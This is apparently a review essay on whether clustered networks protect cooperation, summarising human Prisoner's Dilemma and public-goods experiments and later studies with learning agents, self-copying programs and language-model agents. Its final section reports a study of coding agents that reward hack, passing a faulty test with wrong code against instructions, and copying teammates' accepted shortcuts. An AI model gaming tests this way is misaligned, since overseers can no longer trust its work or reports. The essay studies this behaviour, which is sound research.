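Players apparently did not copy their most successful neighbours. In Grujić and colleagues' experiment, more than 70% of choices matched what the best-earning neighbour had done, but many choices match by chance when there are only two actions, and the researchers found about as many matches after randomly swapping players' positions in the data. When asked afterwards, no player reported copying the best earner. In the larger experiment, differences in neighbours' payoffs did not predict players' choices, even though the payoffs were on the screen.

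Most players were conditional cooperators, whose choices depended on how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call them "moody" because their own previous choice also mattered. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate, and were no more likely to do so when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

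This behaviour removes the protection that a cluster has under unconditional imitation. Under that rule, a cooperator in the corner of a 3×3 block has five defecting neighbours but copies the successful player in the centre. A conditional cooperator in that corner responds to the five defectors. A player who defects may not return to cooperating even if the cluster does well, because players who have just defected do not cooperate more when their neighbours cooperate. Defectors outside the block also have no reason to start cooperating, however much its members earn.

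*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) put these responses into a model and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' results agreed with this prediction, but the model did not predict that cooperation would keep declining slowly after the first rounds. They suggest that some conditional cooperators gradually became defectors.

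Not everyone responded to their neighbours. In the third phase of the earlier experiment, Grujić and colleagues classified 91 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators, 69 as always or mostly defecting, and only nine as always or mostly cooperating. Those nine had an average of 1.33 neighbours of their own kind, compared with about 0.39 expected by chance. This suggests some clustering, but nine people are too few to form much of a community.

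### How far planted players' influence travels

Conditional cooperation might still make dense communities useful, because cooperating neighbours could encourage each other. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) tested this with groups of 24 people recruited online. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of a 10-point allowance to contribute to a common project. Contributions increased in value and benefited both the contributor and their neighbours, but each player did better by keeping the points.

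In one experiment, each participant had five neighbours on one of five networks. The most clustered network was four separate communities of six people, with everyone in a community linked (a clustering coefficient of 1), and the least clustered had random links (0.09). Contributions declined similarly on all five networks, with no significant difference between them in any round.

Suri and Watts then replaced four players in each group with computer players that contributed either 10 points or nothing in every round. They spread the computer players out so that almost every person was linked to exactly one. People contributed more when the computer players were cooperators and less when they were defectors. The effect was not consistently larger on networks with more triangles.

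Two people linked to the same planted player contributed more similar amounts when they were also linked to each other, forming a triangle. This link raised contributions when the planted player cooperated and lowered them when the planted player defected. A dense community of conditional cooperators can therefore reinforce defection as easily as cooperation.

In a third set of experiments, Suri and Watts placed the planted cooperators in two adjacent pairs. This did not raise contributions beyond their immediate neighbours, and people two links away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had without planted players. People directly linked to two planted cooperators contributed more than people linked to none, but less than people linked to one. Suri and Watts suggest that too many unconditional cooperators encourage others to take advantage of them. They conclude that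 planted cooperators do the most good when spread across many groups, which is the opposite of putting them in one community.

The experiments did not test how far the influence of planted defectors travels. The defectors were spread out like the first set of cooperators, so almost everyone was next to one. They were present from the first round and could not change strategy. The results therefore show how people respond to committed defectors while a group is forming its habits, but not whether a group that already cooperates could withstand them.

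### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had failed because cooperation was not valuable enough for the number of neighbours. They tested whether the mathematicians' condition, that the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed the number of neighbours k, also holds for people. Each player was placed on a ring network, with the same number of neighbours on each side, and played the donation game with all of them.

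In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (b/c) was 6 and each player had two neighbors (k = 2). Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when the players' positions were fixed, but declined when the researchers reshuffled the players every round. Different people played the two versions, so learning carried over from one version to the other cannot explain the difference.

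An online experiment with 1,163 people tested all nine combinations of b/c and k, with each set to 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation fell at first but was stable in the second half of the 15 rounds. In the other six, including those where b/c equaled k, it kept falling. Final cooperation was significantly higher when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal. Cooperation also declined when players were reshuffled, even if b/c exceeded k.

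Rand and colleagues also measured assortment by comparing the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours with the share among a defector's. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators formed clusters and had a clearly higher share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did. Defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators in this case. When b/c was at or below k, no such clusters formed and defectors earned more.

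This is the clearest evidence that clusters can protect human cooperators when everyone's links are fixed. But even with b/c above k, players whose neighbours were all cooperating switched to defection 5.1% of the time. If 24 people were all cooperating and each switched independently at this rate, the chance that nobody would defect in the next round would be only about 28%. A cluster that lasts for many rounds must therefore repeatedly survive defections by its own members. Unlike committed defectors, however, these people could switch back in the following round.

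When b/c was equal to or below k, players with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 14.1% of the time. Defection was therefore more common when conditions were unfavourable to cooperation, even among players whose neighbours were not exploiting them. Players in an earlier experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues switched spontaneously at a very high rate, and Rand and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that these players may have correctly judged the game unfavourable to cooperation.

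*Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2017) reports that fixed links helped cooperation in a 50-round game with Chinese university students. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2. The median player cooperated in 38% of rounds on a fixed ring where everyone had two neighbours, compared with 4% when players met two random opponents each round. Cooperation on the ring rose slowly after the first ten rounds. Cooperators clustered there, and players who cooperated more also earned more.

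With four fixed neighbours, the median fell to 9%. The theory predicts a fall, but under its strict rule (b/c > k), cooperation should not have lasted even with two neighbours, because b/c only equalled k.

Li and colleagues then added a third action, punishment, which took one point from the punisher and four from the other player. Punishment did not increase cooperation, even though one might expect cooperators to use it against defectors at the edges of their clusters. With two neighbours, median cooperation was still 37%, but cooperation now slowly declined. Assortment was lower, and the median payoff per round fell from 1.52 to 0.58, about the same as without a fixed network.

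Players mostly used punishment in place of defection. Li and colleagues suggest that punishment sent a mixed signal, because a player who loses points may see the loss as an attack instead of a request to cooperate. Punishing also meant not cooperating in that round, so it could interrupt the mutual help that kept a cluster together. The result does not show how punishment would work if players could cooperate and punish in the same round.

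### Why the experiments disagree

Rand and colleagues compare experiments by converting their payoffs into an equivalent of b/c. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, it is

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S)

This quantity is exactly b/c for the donation game and 17/3, or about 5.67, for the Spanish experiments. Rand and colleagues estimate it at 2.67 for Suri and Watts' game.

| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | b/c or equivalent | Did cooperation last? |
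|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.67 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | No |
| Rand and colleagues | 2 | 4 or 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 2 | Yes, at a moderate level |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 2 | At a low level |

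The rule explains the first two failures but not the next two. Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, and that high-school students may experiment more than older players. Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that cooperation would have lasted with more runs or older players. Each of the two networks had more than 600 people, enough for many separate clusters to form.

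The rule's success on rings is also slightly puzzling, because the proof assumes that agents copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Rand and colleagues suggest another reason why it might work for people. A cooperator pays kc and receives b from each cooperating neighbour. If b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for the cooperator to earn more than it would if everyone defected. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it could then keep cooperating at the edge of a cluster.

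This could also explain Li and colleagues' results. With two neighbours, a cooperator paid 4 in total and received 4 from each cooperating neighbour, so one was enough to break even. With four neighbours, a cooperator paid 8 and needed two. But the explanation does not fit the Spanish experiments, where a cooperator could never earn less than zero, the payoff for mutual defection. If avoiding a loss were enough, cooperation should have lasted there too.

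The shape of the network may also matter. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, only the two people at the ends of an unbroken row of cooperators are next to defectors, however long the row is. A block of cooperators on a grid has defectors along all its sides, so more of its members see neighbours defecting and may stop cooperating. The ring and grid studies also used different payoffs and players, so the experiments did not isolate this possible explanation.

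The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists several possible reasons why experiments do not match theory, including conditional cooperation, low benefits relative to costs, the number and positions of the first cooperators, and players learning from each other that defection earns more. The evidence suggests that fixed links can help people sustain cooperation when they have few neighbours and cooperation is valuable, but the condition b/c > k does not reliably predict when this will happen.

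### When people can choose their neighbours

On a fixed network, conditional cooperators can respond to a defecting neighbour only by defecting too, which also hurts any cooperating neighbours. If players can change their links, they can cut their link to the defector and keep helping everyone else.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when players could update their links frequently but failed when updates were rare. Players preferred to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. The benefit of cooperating was only twice its cost, and players had 3.25 neighbours on average, so the rule for fixed networks would not have predicted cooperation.

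Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let players choose whom to drop and whom to approach, whereas in the experiment above the computer offered changes to randomly chosen links. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds and could see everyone's recent choices. Either partner could end a link, but both had to agree to form one. When players could make at least one change every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed near the end.

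When players could make three or five changes after every round, almost everyone was linked to almost everyone else by round 4, so cooperation was high in groups that were close to well mixed. The clusters that cooperators formed therefore can't have been the main protection at that stage. The ability to choose partners may have encouraged people to cooperate in the first place.

Cooperators linked to each other more often than expected by chance, mostly by avoiding defectors when forming new links rather than by dropping existing links to them. Only 10% of changes to links were deletions. When a few people began to defect late in the game, cooperators often defected too instead of cutting them off, and defection then spread through the dense network.

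The payoffs explain why players kept these links. Two linked cooperators earned 4 each, while a cooperator linked to a defector lost 1 and the defector earned 7. Players could make only a few changes, and a cooperator gained more from adding another cooperator than from dropping a defector. Two linked defectors earned 1 each, so defectors had a reason to keep all their links.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues raised a cooperator's loss to a defector from 1 to 5 and made two defectors lose 1 each. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. Cooperation was higher and lasted longer. In most trials with changeable links, it exceeded 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds. By Rand and colleagues' formula, the new payoffs raised the equivalent of b/c only from 2.2 to about 2.4, far below the five neighbours players started with. The stronger reason to cut harmful links therefore explains the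 rise in cooperation better than a larger benefit from cooperation does.

Wang and colleagues ran 94 games of 24 players each with only 108 different people, so each person played about 21 games on average. Their statistical analysis accounted for repeated play, but the results may partly reflect habits that developed in this small pool.

### Arranging cooperators into clusters

In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) separated the effects of changeable links from those of reputations. They assigned 2,675 participants to groups that started on clustered or random networks, with fixed or changeable links and different amounts of information about past behaviour. When links were fixed, the initial clustering predicted cooperation, unlike in Suri and Watts' experiment. It did not predict cooperation when players could change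 their links. Reputations affected whom players chose as partners, while the ability to change links determined how much players cooperated.

According to a summary by Northwestern University, some fixed networks did as well as changeable ones under "targeted choice", where players could treat neighbours differently. A player could then limit exploitation by defecting against one neighbour and cooperating with the others, without cutting a link. This suggests that fixed networks usually fail partly because players can't punish defectors without also punishing their cooperating neighbours.

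In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, cooperation declined even when players received recommendations to change their links in ways meant to cluster cooperators. Groups began with an average of 69.5% cooperating. With fixed links, this fell to 42.8% by round 15. Cooperation ended at about 61% with the clustering recommendations and 57% with random ones, so most of the improvement over fixed links also occurred without deliberate clustering.

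Moving can have a similar effect to changing links. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, people played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid and could move to nearby places. Clusters of cooperators formed but soon dissolved, because the cooperators at their edges stopped tolerating exploitation.

### Who gets the protection

A separate community can protect its members without making the whole population more cooperative. Wang and colleagues' original payoffs show how large the difference can be. Suppose 12 of 24 players always cooperate and 12 always defect. Each would earn the following per round:

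| Links | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 32 | 95 |
| Two separate communities, each fully linked | 44 | 11 |

Separation makes each cooperator 12 points better off, but half the population still defects, and the total payoff falls from 1,524 to 660. Everyone benefits in the longer run only if defectors start cooperating. They have good reason to, because a defector who switched and joined the cooperators' community would earn 48 points instead of 11, but the cooperators would have to accept former defectors.

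In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* (2015), Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan let players change their links, and varied whether players knew everyone's past behaviour and whether they could see the whole network. Knowing past behaviour was crucial for high cooperation. When players could also see the network, cooperators found each other and formed a separate community that cooperated more than the rest, but overall cooperation did not increase, so the extra information did not protect everyone.

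*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours on relatively fixed networks, but only selfishness spread on more changeable ones. A cooperator can therefore still learn defection from a neighbour before either of them cuts the link. People on the more changeable networks often switched to cooperation too, but they did so whatever their neighbours did.

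### Starting small and meeting defectors later

Experiments on growing groups come closest to testing whether cooperators benefit from a head start. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber started with pairs and gradually added newcomers who knew how the group had behaved. These groups often coordinated better than groups that started large.

Weber's players, however, faced a coordination problem rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group, so a player who expected the others to make a high effort did best by matching it. Newcomers had nothing to gain by exploiting an established group. The experiment shows that a group can pass on a good habit as it grows, but it did not test whether the group can keep that habit when members could gain by breaking it.

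In *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods provision* (2014), Gary Charness and Chun-Lei Yang used a game in which players could gain by contributing less. Players began in small groups, which could merge with others or vote to exclude members. Contributions were very high. But players knew that bad behaviour could get them excluded, so the groups' success cannot be credited to starting small alone.

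Wang and colleagues started some groups as four fully linked communities of six and others on a random network, and this made no substantial difference to cooperation. The comparison is weaker evidence about timing than it might seem. The members of each community had not yet played together in that game, so the communities were not established clusters of cooperators. Members could also link to outsiders almost immediately.

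None of these experiments added committed defectors to a cluster that was already cooperating. Suri and Watts used committed defectors, but from the first round. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, clusters of cooperators withstood defections that arose later, but the people who defected could return to cooperating.

An experiment could combine the two designs. Groups would play on Rand and colleagues' ring, with b/c above k, until cooperation was stable. The experimenter would then replace one or two people with computer players who always defect. In one comparison group, the same number of computer defectors would play from the start. In a second, the experimenter would shuffle everyone's positions just before adding the defectors, to break up any clusters. Researchers would need to record the choices of people both next to a defector and farther away, because the defector's immediate neighbours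 might stop cooperating while the rest of the ring kept cooperating.

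## Experiments with AI agents

Most of the theory assumes that agents copy successful neighbours, but people in the laboratory mostly did not. Some AI agents learn by trial and error from their own rewards, some are programs that copy themselves over other programs, and language models usually just respond to a written account of the game so far. These differences matter because a cluster of cooperators can only spread, or resist defectors at its edges, if its success affects what nearby agents do.

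### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid with four neighbours each. Every agent trained its own small neural network by reinforcement learning. It tried both cooperating and defecting, and became more likely to repeat whichever had brought it more reward, without copying other agents.

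When agents learned only from their own payoffs, cooperation disappeared in both of the Prisoner's Dilemmas for which Ren and colleagues give final figures. These were donation games with b/c at 11 and about 4.3, both above the threshold of about 4 for death-birth updating. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns agents that inherit or copy strategies. Because these agents learned only from their own payoffs, they ended up defecting, as they would have under the best-response rule.

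Ren and colleagues then let agents rate their neighbours. Each agent's reward was its payoff multiplied by a number from 0.6, for the worst reputation, to 1, for the best. Agents also learned to rate others in ways that raised their own payoffs. They came to rate defectors close to 0, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even when the temptation to defect was high.

These ratings change the game. With S at −0.33 and the reputations just given, the rewards are roughly:

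| Cooperating neighbours | A cooperator's reward | A defector's reward, T = 1.30 | A defector's reward, T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.64 |

Cooperating is now in an agent's interest if enough of its neighbours cooperate. At T = 1.30, three of its four neighbours must cooperate, and at T = 1.37, all four must. An agent inside a cluster of cooperators therefore has an incentive to keep cooperating, while one among defectors has an incentive to keep defecting. This should in principle give established cooperators an advantage, but Ren and colleagues did not test that.

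Their populations went through the enduring and expanding periods familiar from simulations with copying. The surviving clusters of cooperators began to grow once agents had learned to rate defectors badly. Ren and colleagues conclude that clustering strengthened cooperation, but their own comparison with well-mixed populations points the other way:

| Arrangement | Cooperation at T = 1.30 | Cooperation at T = 1.37 |
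|---|---|---|
| Grid, three neighbours | 97% | 65% |
| Grid, four neighbours | 82% | 15% |
| Grid, eight neighbours | 1% | 0% |
| Well mixed, one partner | 99% | 99% |
| Well mixed, four partners | 99% | 98% |
| Well mixed, eight partners | 0% | 0% |

With four partners each, well-mixed agents cooperated far more than agents on the grid. Clusters formed and grow on the grid, but cooperation didn't need them, though watching only the grid would have suggested that it did. The number of partners mattered much more. The reward calculation doesn't explain why eight partners were too many, since it requires a similar share of cooperating partners in each case. Agents may have found it harder to learn useful ratings when so many others affected their payoffs.

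The protection was also fragile. When 10% of the agents on the grid put their payoffs ahead of their reputations, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 82% to 35%. With 30%, it fell to zero. If they were placed at random, 10% would give about a third of all agents at least one such neighbour. The agents that prioritised payoffs were present while the others were still learning, so the result doesn't show how they would have affected a community that already cooperated.

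### Fewer neighbours and longer paths

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also used agents that learn only from their own rewards, but let them see an opponent's previous move, so they could learn a version of tit-for-tat. The 32 agents played a repeated donation game with b/c = 5, each time against a random neighbour. Son and colleagues generated 100 random networks, 100 scale-free networks, and 100 rings with some links rewired.

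More neighbours generally meant more defection. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents exceeded 20%, which gives each agent about six neighbours. Son and colleagues explain this through retaliation. Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation brings the highest reward as long as future rewards count for more than a fifth of present ones. But if an agent's next opponent is usually a different agent with a different strategy, it has little chance to learn that defecting now will reduce its later rewards.

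This explanation can't account for the results on the rewired rings, where agents always had four neighbours on average. Mutual defection on these rings stayed below 60% when the average distance between agents was more than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90% when the distance was below 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection reaches everyone sooner when paths are short. That is plausible, but rewiring a ring also destroys its triangles, and they did not report the effect of clustering separately. Their networks could help to separate the two effects, because rewiring just a few links shortens paths a lot while leaving most triangles in place.

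In further runs, agents could play any other agent and learned to choose their partners. Mutual cooperation became common, whereas random matching on the densest networks had led to defection. As in the experiments where people chose their partners, cooperation did not require a sparse network.

Mutual cooperation depended on what agents knew. It fell below 30% when they saw one past move and the opponent's identity. A defector then only had to learn to exploit the one agent it selected, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each of several exploiters. Mutual cooperation recovered to more than 50% when agents saw the last five or ten moves.

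### Programs that overwrite each other

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16,384 tiny computer programs could spread only by copying. Each began as 32 random bytes of machine code. In every period, a program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another, and the two shared one memory while they ran. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and the program with more energy ran faster. The machine code had no built-in command for reproducing, so a program multiplied only if its code happened to overwrite its partner's with a copy of itself. Programs that could do this emerged from the random bytes.

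One instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, with a fifth of the stolen energy lost in the transfer. Jha and colleagues count programs that don't steal as cooperators, but this is a loose use of the word because these programs still overwrite their partners.

A program that refrains from stealing gives up 0.8 units for every unit it leaves its partner, so the exchange is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 1.25. Stealing remained rare on a grid with four neighbours, where the death-birth rule would require a ratio above 4 to favour cooperation. It also remained rare in a well-mixed population, where defectors should win easily.

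Something other than clustering must have held it back. Part of the answer is that the thieves' losses accumulated. Two programs that stole from each other wasted energy, ran more slowly and often failed to finish copying themselves. But waste alone was not enough, as Jha and colleagues showed with a simpler well-mixed model in which mutual defection also drained energy and the agent with more energy reproduced. The outcome depended on the order of events:

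- If agents interacted and the richer one then reproduced, defectors took over, because they had just gained from exploiting cooperators.
- If the agents' energy before the interaction decided who would reproduce afterwards, cooperators took over.
- If one agent copied itself onto its partner before they interacted, cooperators also took over.

In the last case, agents interact only with others of the same kind. Copying first therefore produces perfect assortment without a network, and rb exceeds c whenever b exceeds c. When Jha and colleagues let the order evolve, cooperators took over if mutual defection reduced energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population even if it increased energy.

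The grid also made programs more complex and more alike. When some places supplied much more energy than others, well-mixed populations were left with simple programs and little energy. Populations on the grid developed efficient programs in the rich areas, and these programs then spread to poorer ones. In this case the grid protected populations from an uneven environment rather than from defectors.

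A task that required arithmetic gave better evidence that local interaction helps cooperation. Two programs could each work on a private sum or a joint sum. Each got five units of reward if both chose private sums and six if both chose the joint sum. If only one chose the joint sum, it got two and the other got seven, so this was again a Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs mostly came to solve the joint sum, and those on the grid did so significantly more often than well-mixed ones.

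Jha and colleagues also ran what they call an invasion test, without mutation. They put working copiers, the cooperators, into 1% of a population of random code and the stealing instruction into another 1%. Thieves remained below 20% on the grid and in the well-mixed population. But the cooperators were introduced at the same time as the thieves, so the two were competing to colonise random code. A test that introduces thieves after cooperators have filled the grid still needs to be done.

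### Language models that respond to a prompt

A language model playing one of these games receives a text describing the rules and recent choices, and replies with its own choice. Its settings don't change during the game. It can imitate a neighbour if the text reports what the neighbour did and earned, but nothing requires it to. Its habits from training may affect its choices more than its position in the network does.

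*CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of six prominent models in more than 50,000 interactions, found that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once. Repeating the game produced more cooperation, but much of this disappeared when the other players varied. Fixed network links might therefore help by keeping the same partners together, but this result is not evidence that clusters of cooperators do better. The most effective remedies, neither of which needs a network, were mediators to which models could delegate their decisions and binding contracts about payments.

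*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct comparison of a fixed network with a well-mixed population, which is now mainly of historical interest. The study repeated the experiments of Rand and colleagues, in which people on a ring kept cooperating when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prompted to act like human participants.

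In groups of eight agents with two neighbours each and a b/c of 6, GPT-4 cooperated more in the well-mixed population than on the ring, whereas people cooperated more on the ring. GPT-3.5 failed to sustain cooperation on the ring and tended to alternate between higher and lower cooperation from one round to the next. In groups of 25, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs. GPT-4 cooperated a great deal when it had two neighbours and b/c was above 2, and less on denser networks. But defectors earned more than cooperators even where b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, whereas in the human groups cooperators came to earn as much as defectors.

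A smaller test in the 2024 preprint of this work addresses planted defectors more directly. Han and colleagues gave a single agent four cooperating neighbours for five rounds, then replaced the neighbours with defectors in stages. GPT-4 cooperated at a high rate at first but had almost stopped by the time three of its four neighbours defected. Like the conditional cooperators among the human players, such an agent could not keep cooperating at the corner of a cluster. The test followed one agent at a time, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would have collapsed across a whole community.

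### Nine models in place of 1,229 students

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put newer models through the large Spanish experiment, using the same payoffs and networks. They first compared nine open-weight models on the grid with four neighbours. Cooperation varied so much between models that the choice of model clearly mattered, even with the network and payoffs held constant. They continued with a version of Llama 4, because its average came closest to that of the students. Its agents cooperated at these rates:

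| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Network with hubs | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Cooperation was about five points higher with fixed neighbours on the grid, but about five points lower on the network with hubs. If keeping the same neighbours protected these agents, cooperation should have been higher on both networks.

The agents were also too alike to be good stand-ins for people. On the grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the students. Clusters of cooperators last only if some agents cooperate steadily. If nearly everyone cooperates in about three rounds out of ten, neighbours who all cooperate in one round probably won't all cooperate in the next, whatever the structure of the network.

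### Do shortcuts weaken clusters?

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) reports that long-distance links undermine cooperation among language-model agents. The study used 50 agents, each running on a small model with three billion parameters and prompted with one of 16 personality types. An agent could treat each neighbour differently. It saw its history with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and how cooperative its whole neighbourhood had been.

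Qiu compared a "regular" network, on which everyone had four neighbours, with two small-world networks. These are networks made by starting with local links and redirecting some of them to distant agents. There was also a scale-free network with hubs. Cooperation here means the share of links on which both agents cooperated:

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Average path | Over 20 rounds | Over 100 rounds |
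|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.090 | 3.04 | 47.8% | 52.1% |
| 10% of links redirected | 0.343 | 3.64 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 50% of links redirected | 0.138 | 2.97 | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| Scale-free | 0.261 | 2.50 | 42.0% | 46.9% |

Qiu argues that dense local links in the regular network contained defection, while shortcuts let exploitation reach distant clusters. The network properties in Qiu's appendix don't support this. The regular network had the fewest triangles of the four, and shorter paths than the network with 10% of links redirected. A ring of 50 agents, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average path length of about 6.6. The regular network looks much more like a random network in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, so it already had many shortcuts.

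The two small-world networks are a fairer comparison. The one with more redirected links had fewer triangles and less cooperation over 20 rounds, as Qiu's explanation predicts. Over 100 rounds, however, the gap shrank from about nine points to one. Qiu found the same ranking with other random seeds, and shortcuts also reduced cooperation with other models and in populations of up to 300. These repetitions make the result more reliable but can't show that triangles caused it.

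Qiu's experiments that removed information are more helpful. Removing the report on the neighbourhood's behaviour reduced cooperation from about 45% to 25%, while removing the history of play with the particular partner hardly changed it. So these agents responded much more to how their neighbourhood behaved than to how their partner had treated them. A cooperative neighbourhood could therefore sustain itself to some extent, but the same response would also help a defecting one persist.

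Personality affected cooperation more than the choice of network did. Agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time in separate two-player games, and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. On the scale-free network, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents the same personality. A sociable, caring type raised cooperation from 44% to 67%, while a commanding, goal-driven type lowered it to 28%. Part of this effect arises because hubs take part in a large share of all links. Still, like the simulations by Cooper and colleagues, the result suggests that a defecting hub threatens cooperation in its community. The mechanism is different, because neighbours in those simulations copied the hub, and here they only reacted to it.

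### When the instructions themselves are copied

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) uses 50 agents that all ran on GPT-4o, each with a strategy written in English, French or Hindi. The strategies replicated and mutated over 100 generations, while the model stayed the same. This makes the experiment closer to evolutionary theory than experiments in which agents have only a fixed prompt.

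Cooperation persisted on every network, including the complete one, where every agent is linked to every other, so these agents didn't need clusters to sustain it. Scale-free networks had the most cooperation, while on complete and star-shaped networks it swung sharply between extremes. More cooperative agents tended to do better, except on the complete and star-shaped networks.

This fits the theorems loosely, since neither of those networks can favour cooperation under death-birth updating. The comparison is limited because agents in this experiment played repeated games and could write conditional strategies. Language also affected the results, which no theory of networks would predict. Populations using Hindi drifted towards defection, and those using French were the most volatile. Written strategies may mutate differently across languages, or the model may follow them less faithfully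 in some.

### A planted rule-breaker among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to an experiment with planted defectors in a large network of AI agents. It concerns reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which every correct program failed. Vaid instructed them not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

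Such a shortcut differs from defection because an agent that cheats on a test takes nothing from its neighbours. The agents get no payoffs from one another, so honest agents lack the main mechanism behind clusters of cooperators, which is that linked cooperators help one another prosper. But both kinds of bad behaviour may spread through contact, and a network might slow that spread.

The agents did imitate their teammates, although the underlying models did not change. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a shortcut. The records contained the teams' real submissions, so shortcuts would have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy or tempting anyway.

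Vaid's later experiments avoided this by planting the records. One accepted shortcut then raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the shortcut's acceptance. The agents were therefore responding partly to the word "accepted" as a sign of success, somewhat as agents in the simulations copy neighbours with high payoffs. They also copied shortcuts marked as rejected, perhaps because a shortcut showed them a way past a test that honest work could not pass.

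Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, with six neighbours each. The clustered networks were triangular grids, which have a clustering coefficient of 0.4, and the others had random links. One planted agent was fixed to cheat in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. The remaining 191 saw their neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels showing whether it had been accepted.

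On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted shortcut to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions were honest, so a planted cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread. Across the whole experiment, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents.

The planted agent had only six neighbours, so it can't have caused most of the first wave, which included about 21 agents (11% of 191). Vaid found a likely source for the rest in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although nobody had shown them a shortcut. Cheating therefore began in many places at once. Having few links to the outside would not protect a community from cheating that its own members invent, just as wide spacing between founder cells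 can't prevent a cheat from arising by mutation.

After three further rounds, cheating had reached 26% on the clustered networks and 34% on the random ones. The difference is in the direction expected from the cooperative community effect, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect one. Even if the difference is real, clustering may have only slowed the spread of cheating, and five rounds are too few to tell whether it would also limit how far cheating spreads.

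Warnings had a clearer effect than the arrangement of links. When the planted honest agents told others that the test was faulty, cheating stood at 12% after those three rounds instead of 30%, about where it had started. In small teams with one cheater, one warning in the group chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. In the silent networks, the good example set by the planted honest agents was not enough on its own.

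After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the shared record marked the shortcut as accepted, compared with 20% when the shortcut had no label. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before a shortcut is accepted. But the experiment varied the label, not the order in which agents saw the warning and the shortcut. To test whether an early start helps cooperators, a researcher could let a network of agents report the faulty test for several rounds before adding a cheater, then compare the result with a network that had the cheater from the beginning.
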